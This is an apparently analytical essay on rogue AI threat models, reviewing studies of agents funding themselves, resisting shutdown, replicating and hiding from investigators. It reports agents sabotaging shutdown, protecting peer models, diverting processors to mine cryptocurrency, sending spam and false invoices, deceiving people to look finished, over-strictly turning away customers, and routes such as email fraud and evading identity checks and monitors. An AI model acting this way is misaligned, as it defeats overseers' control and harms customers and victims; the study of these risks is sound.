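Astra came first because it did very little. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that it spent little on advertising and read a rule about delivery within 24 hours so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Andon Labs concluded that Astra had worked out that doing nothing was most profitable, though 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) adds that this came more from pessimism than from data. Inaction could win only because the losses left out the cost of running the models, and an agent that had to pay for its own computing would lose money while it waited.

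The test is hard on the agents. Few people could start a profitable company in 77 hours, and Andon Labs had no human competitors to compare them with. The closest comparison with humans is in advertising, where Fable 5.2 turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, against about 4% for a typical business run by people. The agents also worked under limits that a criminal's agent might not have. The rules banned unsolicited messages, and some models limited themselves further. Fable 5.2, for example, refused to enter a false date of birth on a form, although Neon entered one twice.

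In an earlier experiment, however, dropping the rules didn't produce any outside revenue. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300 and an unlocked computer, and were told to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. They sent 2,797 emails and billed strangers $12,431, mostly for work nobody had asked for. Email services blocked the heaviest sender, and one recipient started a public discussion about the spam. The only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself, while the agents spent about $360 of their capital and $2,800 on computing. The researchers stopped the worst offenders and cancelled the invoices, so nobody knows whether some of the strangers would have paid.

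Finding customers seems to be the difficult part. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, one agent had to grow an existing phone app. It made sound changes to the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach people. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue. An agent can test code in seconds, but it has no quick way to find out why strangers aren't interested.

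### Taking computing power within reach

An agent that already works on powerful machines may not need money. *Let It Flow*, a December 2025 paper by Alibaba researchers about training agents, describes such a case. During reinforcement learning, their agent mined cryptocurrency on processors assigned to its training and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. It had not been told to do either. The team found out from the company's security alerts.

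The episode takes up a short passage in a long technical paper, which doesn't give the amount of the proceeds. The episode is good evidence that an agent can divert computing power without being told to, but not that an agent could support itself that way. Alibaba still owned the processors and could take them back as soon as it knew about the diversion.

An ordinary assignment can give an agent a reason to want more computing power. *Landmark new METR report*, an 80,000 Hours article by Wiblin on METR's 2026 study of agents inside AI companies, suggests that this motive arises because developers train models to solve the problem in front of them by whatever means they can find. Wiblin describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use another model through a particular account. The agent found that the account had run out of credit, but it still needed computing power to finish the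 job. Wiblin considers this the case most relevant to rogue deployments, which are sets of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

For an agent inside an AI company, using the company's processors without permission is easier than stealing money or earning it through trade. The agent needs no customers, bank account or proof of identity. It can check immediately whether a processor accepts its commands, but it can't easily tell whether anyone is looking at the usage records.

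### METR's 2024 forecast

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which METR published in November 2024, before most of this evidence existed, found no decisive barrier to rogue agents multiplying on a large scale. Its main example of revenue was business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to have a payment sent to them. METR estimated that if agents took 5% of that market, they would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Sellers of hardware might be wary of buyers with no legal identity, but METR thought agents could probably get past basic checks. Agents could also buy gaming processors from ordinary shops, and METR estimated that these processors made up about a tenth of the computing power available for running models. It also thought agents could probably hide most of their machines.

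The 5% is an assumption, so the estimate shows how much money could be gained, not how likely that is. At $17,520 a year per machine, $200 million would pay for more than 11,000 machines for a year, and even a hundredth of that revenue would pay for more than 100. The revenue forecast could be far too high and the problem could still be serious.

Later evidence only partly supports METR's forecast. The large simulated thefts came from contracts already known to be faulty, and the search of ordinary ones barely covered its costs. The spam and false invoices in Bottleneck Labs' experiment are closer to the fraud METR had in mind, but they brought in no money before the researchers intervened. The agents had only three days and no particular plan, so this crude attempt doesn't refute the forecast. The models in RepliBench could already buy computing power in 2025 but failed the identity check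 completely, which suggests that METR's "basic checks" were then a larger obstacle than it expected.

### How the three routes compare

| Property | Theft from smart contracts | Running a business | Taking computing power within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable end state | Yes: the balance has risen | Yes: the balance has risen | Yes: the processors accept the agent's commands |
| A check the agent can run itself | Yes | Yes, but it may come late | Partly: the agent can't tell whether anyone has noticed |
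| Signs of progress | Yes, in rehearsal | Few: a lack of sales doesn't explain itself | Yes |
| Free retries | Yes in rehearsal, not always for real | No: each attempt costs time and money | Partly: a failure may raise an alarm |
| No adapting opponent | Only in rehearsal | No: suppliers bargain and rivals compete | Only if nobody monitors the machines |
| Definite end | Yes for the theft, no for keeping the money | No | No, if the agent has to keep using them |

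Smart contracts' code and balances are public, so an agent can rehearse a theft as often as it likes on an exact copy that includes every safeguard in the original. The copy lacks only rival attackers, rescuers and the owners' reactions. An agent can't rehearse running a business this way, because its customers can't be copied. Vending-Bench 2 simulates customers, but agents that multiply their money thirtyfold there can still fail to find buyers for a real product.

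Agents do better at some moneymaking tasks scored by a balance than at others, so a checkable balance does not seem to be enough to make earning money a well-specified task. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the thefts with high success rates started from contracts chosen for their flaws, while the agents running businesses had to find their own opportunities. On contracts that had not been chosen for their flaws, GPT-5's margin was also thin. This suggests that exploiting a known flaw is close to a benchmark task, but finding something worth exploiting, or something people will buy, is a separate problem that a balance does not make easier.

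This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent needs only one route that works. An agent that couldn't sell anything might still steal enough to rent a machine, and one already running on unmonitored processors would need to do neither. The easiest route also depends on how much money the agent needs. A few thousand dollars from one faulty contract could keep a single copy running for months, but a growing population of copies would need income that lasts after the easy targets are gone.

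## Evading shutdown and staying undetected

Whether a rogue agent could keep its money and machines from being taken away depends on what "evading shutdown" means. One forecasting project on AI autonomy before 2030 used the criterion that AI systems could avoid "being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'". A reader asked what this required. It might mean keeping spare copies with several cloud providers, so that if one provider closes an account, the remaining copies can start a replacement. Or it might mean getting into secured private computing clusters and operating there, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers. Two forecasters could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether the criterion will be met, because they have different tasks in mind.

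The phrase covers at least four tasks:

| Task | Success condition | Who opposes the agent | What the agent can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an order to stop | The process is still running after the order | Often nobody | Whether it is still running |
| Keep spare copies with several providers | Some copy survives each closure | Providers that close accounts | Which copies still respond |
| Hold out in a secured cluster | A copy survives the owner's efforts to remove it | A security team that controls the machines | Some of what the team does |
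| Stay undetected for months | Nobody has found the agent | Anyone who is looking | Almost nothing |

### Refusing an order to stop

Most experiments concern the narrowest of these tasks. Palisade Research, the nonprofit behind the hacking and replication tests, gave models a short series of maths problems, which they had to request one at a time. Partway through, the models received a message that the next request would shut the machine down. A model could make the request and lose the chance to finish, or interfere with the shutdown program, which it could access on the same machine.

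In the first results, from 2025, models sabotaged their shutdown far less often when instructed to allow it. According to Xataka On's *OpenAI Just Demonstrated That AI Systems No Longer Obey Unconditionally*, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without that instruction and in 7 with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 9 times and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 3 times without the instruction, and neither did with it.

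Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade later tested 13 models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), a philosophical critique of arguments from shutdown resistance to human extinction, summarises the results. The three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the user's message told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the message gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

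Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports the opposite for Grok 4, whose resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter wording. The two accounts may describe different versions of the experiment. Palisade put the instruction sometimes in the user's message and sometimes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a small replication, notes that models resisted more when the instruction was in the system prompt. This is a safety concern because developers would naturally put a standing rule about shutdown there.

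#### Whether the instructions were ambiguous

Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. The models had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, and had to guess which mattered more. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports what happened when the team rebuilt the experiment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions:

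| Condition | Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace Gemini | 100% |
| The shutdown order comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7% failure rate looks worse than it is because the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even handing in the answers early, whereas Palisade counted only successful sabotage. Gemini's written reasoning supports the team's explanation. Whenever it failed to comply despite the advance instruction, it wrote that it needed to finish the task or save its progress. In 89% of those cases, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real puzzle.

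The clearest wording also stopped all resistance by o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. In BlueDot's replication, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and in none with DeepMind's. However, seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, so a company that gave such an order ten thousand times might still see about thirty cases of resistance.

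Palisade's attempts at clearer wording worked less well than Google DeepMind's, even when DeepMind tested them. DeepMind takes this as further evidence that the result depends on wording. It is also a practical problem, because an operator in an emergency can't be sure that their wording will work. One reader doubted that the original instruction was ambiguous at all, since few pupils told during a quiz to let go of their pen if anyone tries to take it would think of hiding it.

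Another reader pointed out that being shut down gets in the way of almost any goal, so later, more capable models will see a reason to resist in more situations, and nobody can write an instruction for every one of those situations. One of the study's authors replied that the experiment shows only that a model will protect the task it is working on, which is much less than a general tendency to protect itself. That seems right about the experiment, but a model that sabotages its shutdown to finish a maths quiz is already treating a harmful act as a step in an ordinary assignment, which is what the clear-goal argument is about.

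#### Other settings

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, Palisade Research also gave a language model control of a robot dog that patrolled a room containing a large shutdown button. After seeing a person press the button, the model interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the rate in simulation, but not to zero.

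*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study by researchers at two Californian universities, reports that all eight models tested sometimes acted to protect themselves or another model, although nobody had told them to. An assigned task doesn't explain this resistance so easily. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of trials when the scenario included another model that it had dealt with before, and in 1% when it was alone.

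Kahn contrasts this with Google DeepMind research from March 2026, in which self-protective scheming almost disappeared once the instructions no longer stressed the goal's importance. The findings are compatible, since the 1% for a model on its own is also close to zero. Another study, summarised by Elstner, found almost no scheming by default in four realistic settings, but high rates under instructions designed to encourage it.

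Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations but denies that this is strong evidence that they would resist when a catastrophe is at stake. Palisade's maths task involved no serious harm, it was only one task, and with clear instructions only one of the 13 models still had a large problem. These are fair objections to drawing conclusions about motives from the experiments, which provide even less evidence about skill.

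### Willingness without much test of ability

A model that resists in 97% of runs is very willing to resist, but it has shown little ability, because the shutdown program was easy to reach and undefended. The company models were running on their developers' servers, not on the machine they kept switched on, so the developer could have ended the session at any time. A low rate is just as poor a measure of ability. GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs after one sentence from the user, though it was no less capable of resisting than before.

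Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, came closer to measuring ability. They told agents to keep a service available to customers while an automatic process kept closing the copies that provided it. Starting more copies in the same place helped only briefly, because the process closed those too. To succeed, an agent had to notice this and move the service out of the process's reach.

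Of 21 model set-ups, 18 started new copies in at least some runs, but 14 never escaped. One Mistral model started new copies in every run but never escaped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet escaped most often, in 70% of its runs. Models typically failed by repeating an action that had stopped working, and RepliBench left the ability to recognise such failures mostly untested. All the rates are multiples of ten, so each probably rests on only a few trials, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Current agents would probably do better, since this version of the task has most of the features that make benchmarks tractable. The agent could count its surviving copies and try again, and its opponent was a program that did not learn.

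Keeping spare copies of itself with several providers is also a fairly well-specified task for an agent. Companies routinely do the same with their websites so that the sites survive a power cut, and the agent gets a clear signal when a copy stops responding. The main difference is that a provider that closes one account may investigate and then warn other providers or give its records to the police, so each closure can make the next one more likely.

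Avoiding shutdown in a secured cluster is much harder, because the owner can inspect the machines, cut their network connection or switch off the power. The closest evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These agents didn't have to break in because the companies had already deployed them there. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them highly robust. It also expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to rise substantially within months, so the finding is a poor guide to agents in December.

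METR acknowledges that companies could withhold information or leave the process without public notice, and that it left out some unflattering claims it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It still stands by its conclusions, but these are broad judgements rather than success rates, so they don't show how close the agents came to succeeding.

### Why an agent can't tell whether it is hidden

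Concealment has a checkable end state, because someone who could read every security team's notes and every police file could tell on any given day whether anyone had found a hidden agent. But the agent can't check this itself, because the people who have the information are the ones it is hiding from.

The agent can observe that nothing has happened to it, but this is weak evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that investigators have already found the agent, and that investigators who find an agent like to watch it for a while, moving against it in any given week with probability 10%. If no new investigators find it in the meantime, then after four quiet weeks the chance that someone has found it is

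0.2 × 0.9^4 / (0.2 × 0.9^4 + 0.8) ≈ 0.14

After a month without trouble, the agent's estimate of the chance that it has been detected has fallen only from 20% to 14%. If the investigators were more patient and had a 2% chance of acting each week, the estimate would fall only to about 19%. So defenders can make silence less informative by waiting, while they learn where the other copies are.

A hidden agent that changes its behaviour to be less conspicuous doesn't find out whether the change helped, which removes most of the benefit of repeated attempts. It may keep a habit that has already given it away, or abandon a safe machine because of a false alarm. The first clear feedback is often a shutdown, which that copy can't learn from, though other copies might if they can work out what went wrong.

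Training against simulated investigators could supply some of the missing feedback. How much this would help against real investigators is uncertain, because they change their methods after every case and don't publish all of them.

Concealment also requires a level of reliability that benchmarks don't measure. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day that could expose it, each with the same independent chance of doing so. To have a 50% chance of going undetected for a year, it must keep that chance below about one in 53,000 per action. At one in 1,000, which would be an excellent error rate on most benchmarks, it has a 50% chance of going undetected for only a week. A suite of a few hundred tasks is too small to distinguish these two error rates.

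The calculation understates the agent's chances in one respect, because it assumes that somebody is watching. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect an AI system that has escaped control, suggests that a rogue agent could often rely on human inattention. Its interviewees said that people supervise agents less as the agents prove useful. One added that agents increasingly build their own software for each job, so finding one agent may not give investigators a signature they can use to find others.

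Staying hidden is much harder once someone has started to look. An agent of modest skill might last a long time in a neglected part of a company's network, but it might be found soon after a search began. METR found that agents inside AI companies in early 2026 could not have hidden a sizeable rogue deployment from an active investigation. A rogue agent that attempts anything large has to act in ways that make a search more likely.

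### Whether people could eliminate scattered agents

METR forecast in 2024 that once rogue agents had formed many hidden groups, shutting them all down would probably be impractical. In an online discussion of the threat, a defender of this view compared the groups to insurgencies and hacker networks, which governments have found very difficult to eliminate fully even at great expense. If rogue agents worked in dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, the discovery of one would not expose the others. The same person thought that agents of roughly human ability could manage this.

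A critic replied that the more work rogue agents do, the easier they are to detect. The critic conceded that it is hard to stop agents from getting money through crime but thought it relatively easy to stop them from spending it on computing power. Rogue agents would also have far less computing power than AI companies, and governments able to agree on a large slowdown of AI development could probably agree to restrict rogue agents too. Others doubted that access to computing power could be cut off so easily. One participant had just rented three powerful servers without any identity check, and some countries might keep lax rules even if most tightened theirs.

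A simple model helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose each copy sets up new copies at an average rate of b per month, and people find and remove each copy at a rate of d per month. If b is greater than d, the chance that a population of n copies ever dies out is

(d/b)^n

With d/b = 0.8, a population that starts from a single copy has an 80% chance of dying out, but one that starts from twenty copies has only about a 1% chance. If d is greater than b, the population is certain to die out eventually, though perhaps slowly. With b = 0.4 and d = 0.5, a population of 1,000 would still number about 300 after a year. Defenders can therefore eliminate the population without finding every copy at once, as long as they find copies faster than the agents replace them and keep doing so for years.

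The formula assumes that finding one copy doesn't help investigators find the rest, and the comparison with insurgents is weakest on this point. Insurgents have different habits, but copies of one model are likely to make similar choices when they face similar problems. An investigator who understands one copy's mistake may therefore be able to find many others that have made it. On the other hand, the agents' custom software makes copies harder to find. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, because no such population of agents has existed yet.

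Unlike insurgents, a rogue AI population also needs graphics processors. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* warns that a replicating population would have "no single off switch", but adds that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) argues that shutting down a released model capable of replicating and adapting could be extraordinarily difficult. An earlier paper by Barnett and two colleagues, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), says the difficulty depends on where the copies run. A few datacentres would be easy to locate and switch off, whereas tracking down copies on personal computers could be "very difficult or effectively impossible". As long as the best models need datacentres, a rogue population would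 have to choose between running a strong model in places that are easy to search and running a weaker one in places that are not.

Stopping every running copy of an AI system might not end the threat. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes containment, which stops a system from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes the threat before anyone lifts the emergency measures. A contained system may have left dormant copies on scattered devices that could restart when the defenders relax. A dormant copy uses no processor time and attracts little attention. According to Barnett, the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and verifying that someone has deleted every copy of a model is an unsolved problem.

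The defenders are now in much the same position as the hidden agent. Their success condition, that no copies remain, is clear, but they can't check it, because a month with no sign of activity may mean only that the remaining copies are dormant. With an open-weight model they can't achieve it at all, because thousands of people may have lawful copies, and any of them could cause the same problem again.

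Nobody has the authority to carry out a worldwide search either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that no party can enforce a shutdown everywhere such a population runs once it is at large. *Infinite Potential*, by the American research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played a US National Security Council responding to a global cyberattack by rogue agents. Establishing who was responsible emerged as a central problem. Governments might lose days deciding whether they faced a rogue agent or a hostile state, during which the agents could keep spreading.

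More drastic measures exist, but they would do enormous damage. Barnett cites another RAND report that considers shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, and adds that even these might fail because some datacentres have shielding. Gruetzemacher would shut down power grids only in incidents that threaten human existence, since losing power could cut off life-support equipment. No government would take such measures to remove a few hundred copies committing petty fraud, so a small population might survive even if its agents were poor at hiding.

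The claim that rogue agents could survive on this scale is much more modest than the comparison with insurgencies first suggests. The person who made that comparison accepted that governments could limit the agents' numbers, and did not argue that the agents could hold even 5% of the world's graphics processors or that being able to survive would let them take over. The critic mostly argued that rogue agents would fall behind and that governments could restrict them, which doesn't require finding every copy. Both could be right if a remnant survived but stayed too small to do much, though it could still become dangerous if it could wait for better models to copy.

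## Whether strategy and judgement are the limit

If some rogue agents survived a search, the harm they did later would depend partly on how well they planned. They would have to decide which risks to take and guess what the people hunting them would do next. In early 2026 agents were markedly worse at this than at programming, which is the best evidence for the safety-margin argument. People often call the missing ability "judgement", a word that covers at least three abilities, and agents are weaker in some of these than in others.

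### Strategy, predicting opponents and improvisation

*Strategy* is choosing what to pursue, in what order, at what risk, and when to stop. *Predicting an opponent* is working out what someone who wants the plan to fail will notice and do. *Improvisation* is getting past an unforeseen obstacle without changing the aim.

An army engineer who finds a bridge destroyed can see the problem and improvise by building a raft. The army also has to decide whether to cross the river at all, which is a question of strategy, and work out whether the enemy is waiting on the far bank, which is a question about an opponent. An engineer who builds excellent rafts may have no idea how to answer either question.

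Agents often get an error message when they hit an obstacle, but not when they make a bad plan. When an agent in Anthropic's tests met unfamiliar hardware, it could read what had gone wrong and try something else. But when Mona, the café's agent, placed a technically flawless order for far too many rubber gloves, nothing stopped it. The harm from a bad plan may show up weeks later, mixed with the effects of everything else the agent did. Opponents can be even harder to learn from, since someone who has seen through a plan has good reason not to say so.

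### METR's finding in early 2026

METR's *Progress Report* (June 2026) summarises the organisation's study of agents inside four AI companies. Where progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as rewriting existing programs, finding security flaws and making code run faster. In the MirrorCode benchmark, agents could recreate complex programs that would take people weeks, using a different programming language and without seeing the original code. Agents were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or modelling adversaries.

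METR based this on six benchmarks (four of them its own), research on how benchmark results translate to real work, public information about agents' performance, and what the companies told it about their use of agents. It also set eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Finally, it considered the conspicuous lack of evidence that any of the four companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions (Kanke, *rTaste*, 2026).

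With so many sources, the finding is unlikely to be a quirk of one benchmark. But it is broad, and METR's summary doesn't quantify "significantly weaker". The lack of delegation is also ambiguous evidence. A company might not give an agent a budget because the agent plans badly, because the company doesn't trust the agent's motives, or because it wants a person to be accountable.

The distinction between improvisation and the other two abilities fits METR's conclusion that these agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not hide a large one or make one robust. Starting agents on machines already within reach is mostly technical work, whereas hiding them from investigators requires predicting where the investigators will look.

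The agents' real misbehaviour also looked more like improvisation than strategy. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This may mean that agents can't plan that far ahead or that they have no such aim, and the incidents aren't enough to tell which.

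One of METR's experiments suggests that monitoring can limit these agents, as well as poor judgement. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitoring software with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately. The companies' most capable models have to do long chains of reasoning in writing, so METR concluded that beating such monitors would be very hard for them. This protection would work even against a gifted strategist, as long as the written reasoning accurately reflected the model's thinking and somebody checked it, but it would not work against a copy running on a stranger's machine.

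### Choosing experiments

Scientific research can be used to measure some kinds of judgement, because a researcher with a limited budget has to decide what to try before knowing what will work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides "research taste" into picking problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and tests the last two.

The model under test never writes the code for an experiment. It describes the experiment to another agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, which runs it and reports back. The model then chooses the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of computing on one powerful graphics processor or 120 hours have passed. There are eight tasks in AI research, each with a numerical score. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.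 A model's main result is its compute multiplier:

multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

where both times are for reaching the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing time as the experts. Its runs cost an average of $282, against $9,123 for a human attempt. The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, whereas it had previously doubled every 14 months.

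This is faster than some informed observers expected. In April 2026, Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research that, at the current rate of progress, AI seemed at least several years away from using expensive resources more efficiently than top human experts. Six months later, Opus 5.5 did something similar, although the tasks could be scored quickly and reliably, and the experts it was compared with were not necessarily the best in their fields.

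Another measure from the same runs shows no acceleration. The quality of a model's final result relative to the experts', regardless of computing time, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. Both trends can hold if experts progress quickly at first and slowly later. Suppose an expert reaches a quarter of the final score after 5 hours, half after 10 and all of it after 40. A model that goes from a quarter of the expert's score to half doubles its multiplier, from 0.125 to 0.25. When its score doubles again, its multiplier quadruples to 1. Jaffe and Sherburn reduce this effect by comparing each model with whichever of three reference points is closest in date, but some of the acceleration may still come from the shape of the experts' curve.

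They also made four of the tasks messier by hiding the scoring method and the intermediate scores. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models built their own tests in almost every run, but Opus 4.5's tests often predicted the real score poorly. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison disadvantages the models because the human experts had seen their scores. If hiding the score does halve the multiplier, and the three-month doubling time also holds for messy tasks, hiding the score sets a model back by only about three months of progress.

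The models still made some poor decisions. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. None of 540 model submissions contained a component new to the scientific literature, but neither did the human experts' submissions.

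A side experiment in *TasteVal* tests something closer to what a covert operation would need, since an agent with one chance to get past a security team has to rely on foresight. Models had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments without running them. Their accuracy is about halfway between that of a crude guess that the score won't change and the limit set by random variation. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of that gap by about October 2030. So models are quickly getting better at choosing experiments when they can see the results, but only slowly better at predicting the results.

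### Choosing what to work on

Jaffe and Sherburn assigned the models research problems, but Kanke had agents choose their own, which is closer to strategy. Six models, working both alone and in teams, read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper they proposed five cheap experiments, forecast the outcomes and ranked the experiments by how worthwhile they were. Another agent then attempted all the experiments, and three AI models judged the results.

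Of 415 proposals, 194 were sound, valuable and new. An agent's first choice was the judges' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the agent had written down first. The agents' forecasts were also not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the proposals. The agents could clearly produce good options, but it is less clear that they could pick the best. Seven papers may be too few to detect a modest ability to choose, and no human researchers did the same exercise for comparison.

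A benchmark called TASTE does include a human comparison. It has 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, with experienced researchers' verdicts on which is better. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with these verdicts 77% of the time, and *TASTE* concludes that models do worse. One reader objected that the researchers had discussed and adjusted their judgements, which the models could not do, and that people agreed more than chance only after the discussion. The reply conceded both points but defended how the models were tested. It is therefore uncertain whether the models did worse because of poor judgement or because they had no discussion.

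Kanke also found that agents often had the same ideas. For one paper, the four larger models from two companies all wrote the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or in teams. If rogue agents are this predictable, a security team could run the same model to learn what a rogue copy would probably try.

### Whether the tests include an opponent

None of these studies measures judgement against an opponent, who, unlike an experiment, can adapt to make the next attempt fail. Agents have also improved at freelance work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of projects at least as well as a professional. In November 2026 the best agent's share was 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

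This test has no opponent either. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required interaction with people, and types of work whose results take time to appear. The remaining projects are still messier than a typical benchmark, because people judge each result by hand and half of the projects took professionals more than 11.5 hours. The rise is good evidence that agents have improved at long jobs that no program can score, but poor evidence about stealth, which involves both interaction with people and results that take time to appear.

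### Whether skill carries over

Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, doubts that judgement improves automatically as agents get better at well-specified tasks. If it did, developers would produce better strategists without trying to. Greenblatt defines judgement as making good decisions in cases that aren't straightforward, and thinks that in many fields it is improving substantially more slowly than agents' general ability. This may be because judgement comes mostly from reinforcement learning in the same field or from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Greenblatt estimates that pretraining is improving perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall, but thinks it might speed up in 2026.

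In Greenblatt's attempts to automate safety research, poor judgement was the biggest obstacle. Greenblatt often got around it by making the agents work much more thoroughly than a person would, which meant a lot of extra work of little value. A hidden agent could not do this so freely, because every extra action is another chance for someone to notice it.

Agents may also do well on checkable projects partly because the work splits up easily, as a commenter on Redwood Research's essay argued. If so, more training of the same kind might help less with tasks that have to be planned as a whole.

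In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between tasks by training copies of a small model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. Some copies answered mathematics questions that a program could check. Others held open-ended conversations, which a second AI model scored according to human preferences. The table also includes a model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions.

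| Training | Programming test | Open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, with a program checking answers | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Checkable questions from many fields, 46 times as many | 85.4% | 30.3% |
| Conversation, with an AI model scoring replies | 82.3% | 61.2% |

The copy trained on mathematics got much better at programming, although it had practised almost none. This supports the clear-goal argument, which depends on skill carrying over from one checkable task to another. The same copy gained about as many points at conversation, but its score there was still low. The model trained on far more checkable questions scored hardly any better, as we would expect if the safety-margin argument were right. The low ceiling came from the kind of training rather than the model, since the copy trained on conversation did twice as well with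 no more prompts. The experiment used only small models that answered single messages, and holding a good conversation is very different from outwitting an investigator.

Developers can also make dealing with an opponent a well-specified task by using games, which have a winner. *Strat-Reasoner* (2026) reports that even models trained to reason at length do poorly in settings with several players, because they reason as if they were alone. It describes a way to train them to consider the other players' reasoning, and the improvement carried over to games they had not practised. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) turns open-ended tasks such as creative writing into a game with a secret spy. Players vote on who they think the spy is, and a simple rule rewards them for drawing few votes and for identifying the spy.

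The spy game is meant to improve models at open-ended tasks, but rewarding a model for attracting less suspicion also trains it in stealth. Models could therefore get better at predicting opponents as a by-product of ordinary training, which is partly how they became skilled at hacking. Games are still much easier to learn from than real investigations, because the rules are fixed and the players find out who won. It is unknown how well a skill learned in games would work against a real security team.

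### From "weaker" to "safe"

Agents can be much worse at strategy than at programming and still be good enough at strategy to do harm. The gap between the two can widen while both improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast Anthropic's models were improving. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that the models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

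If agents' progress in judgement has not sped up as much as their progress in programming, the gap between the two skills is growing. A wider gap does not make anyone safer, because a security team has to deal with whatever judgement an agent has, however much better it is at programming.

The gap is easiest to measure in software. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 code changes written by AI models from 2024 and 2025. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had adopted). Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and those faults would also matter to a thief.

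The maintainers' verdicts also improved about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. METR calls this weak evidence, and the difference is no longer statistically significant when the analysis includes only the best models of each period. A gap of this size would not offer much protection, because an agent whose code works half as often as the tests suggest can still write a lot of working code. The gap may be much larger for strategy against an opponent, but nobody has measured it as carefully.

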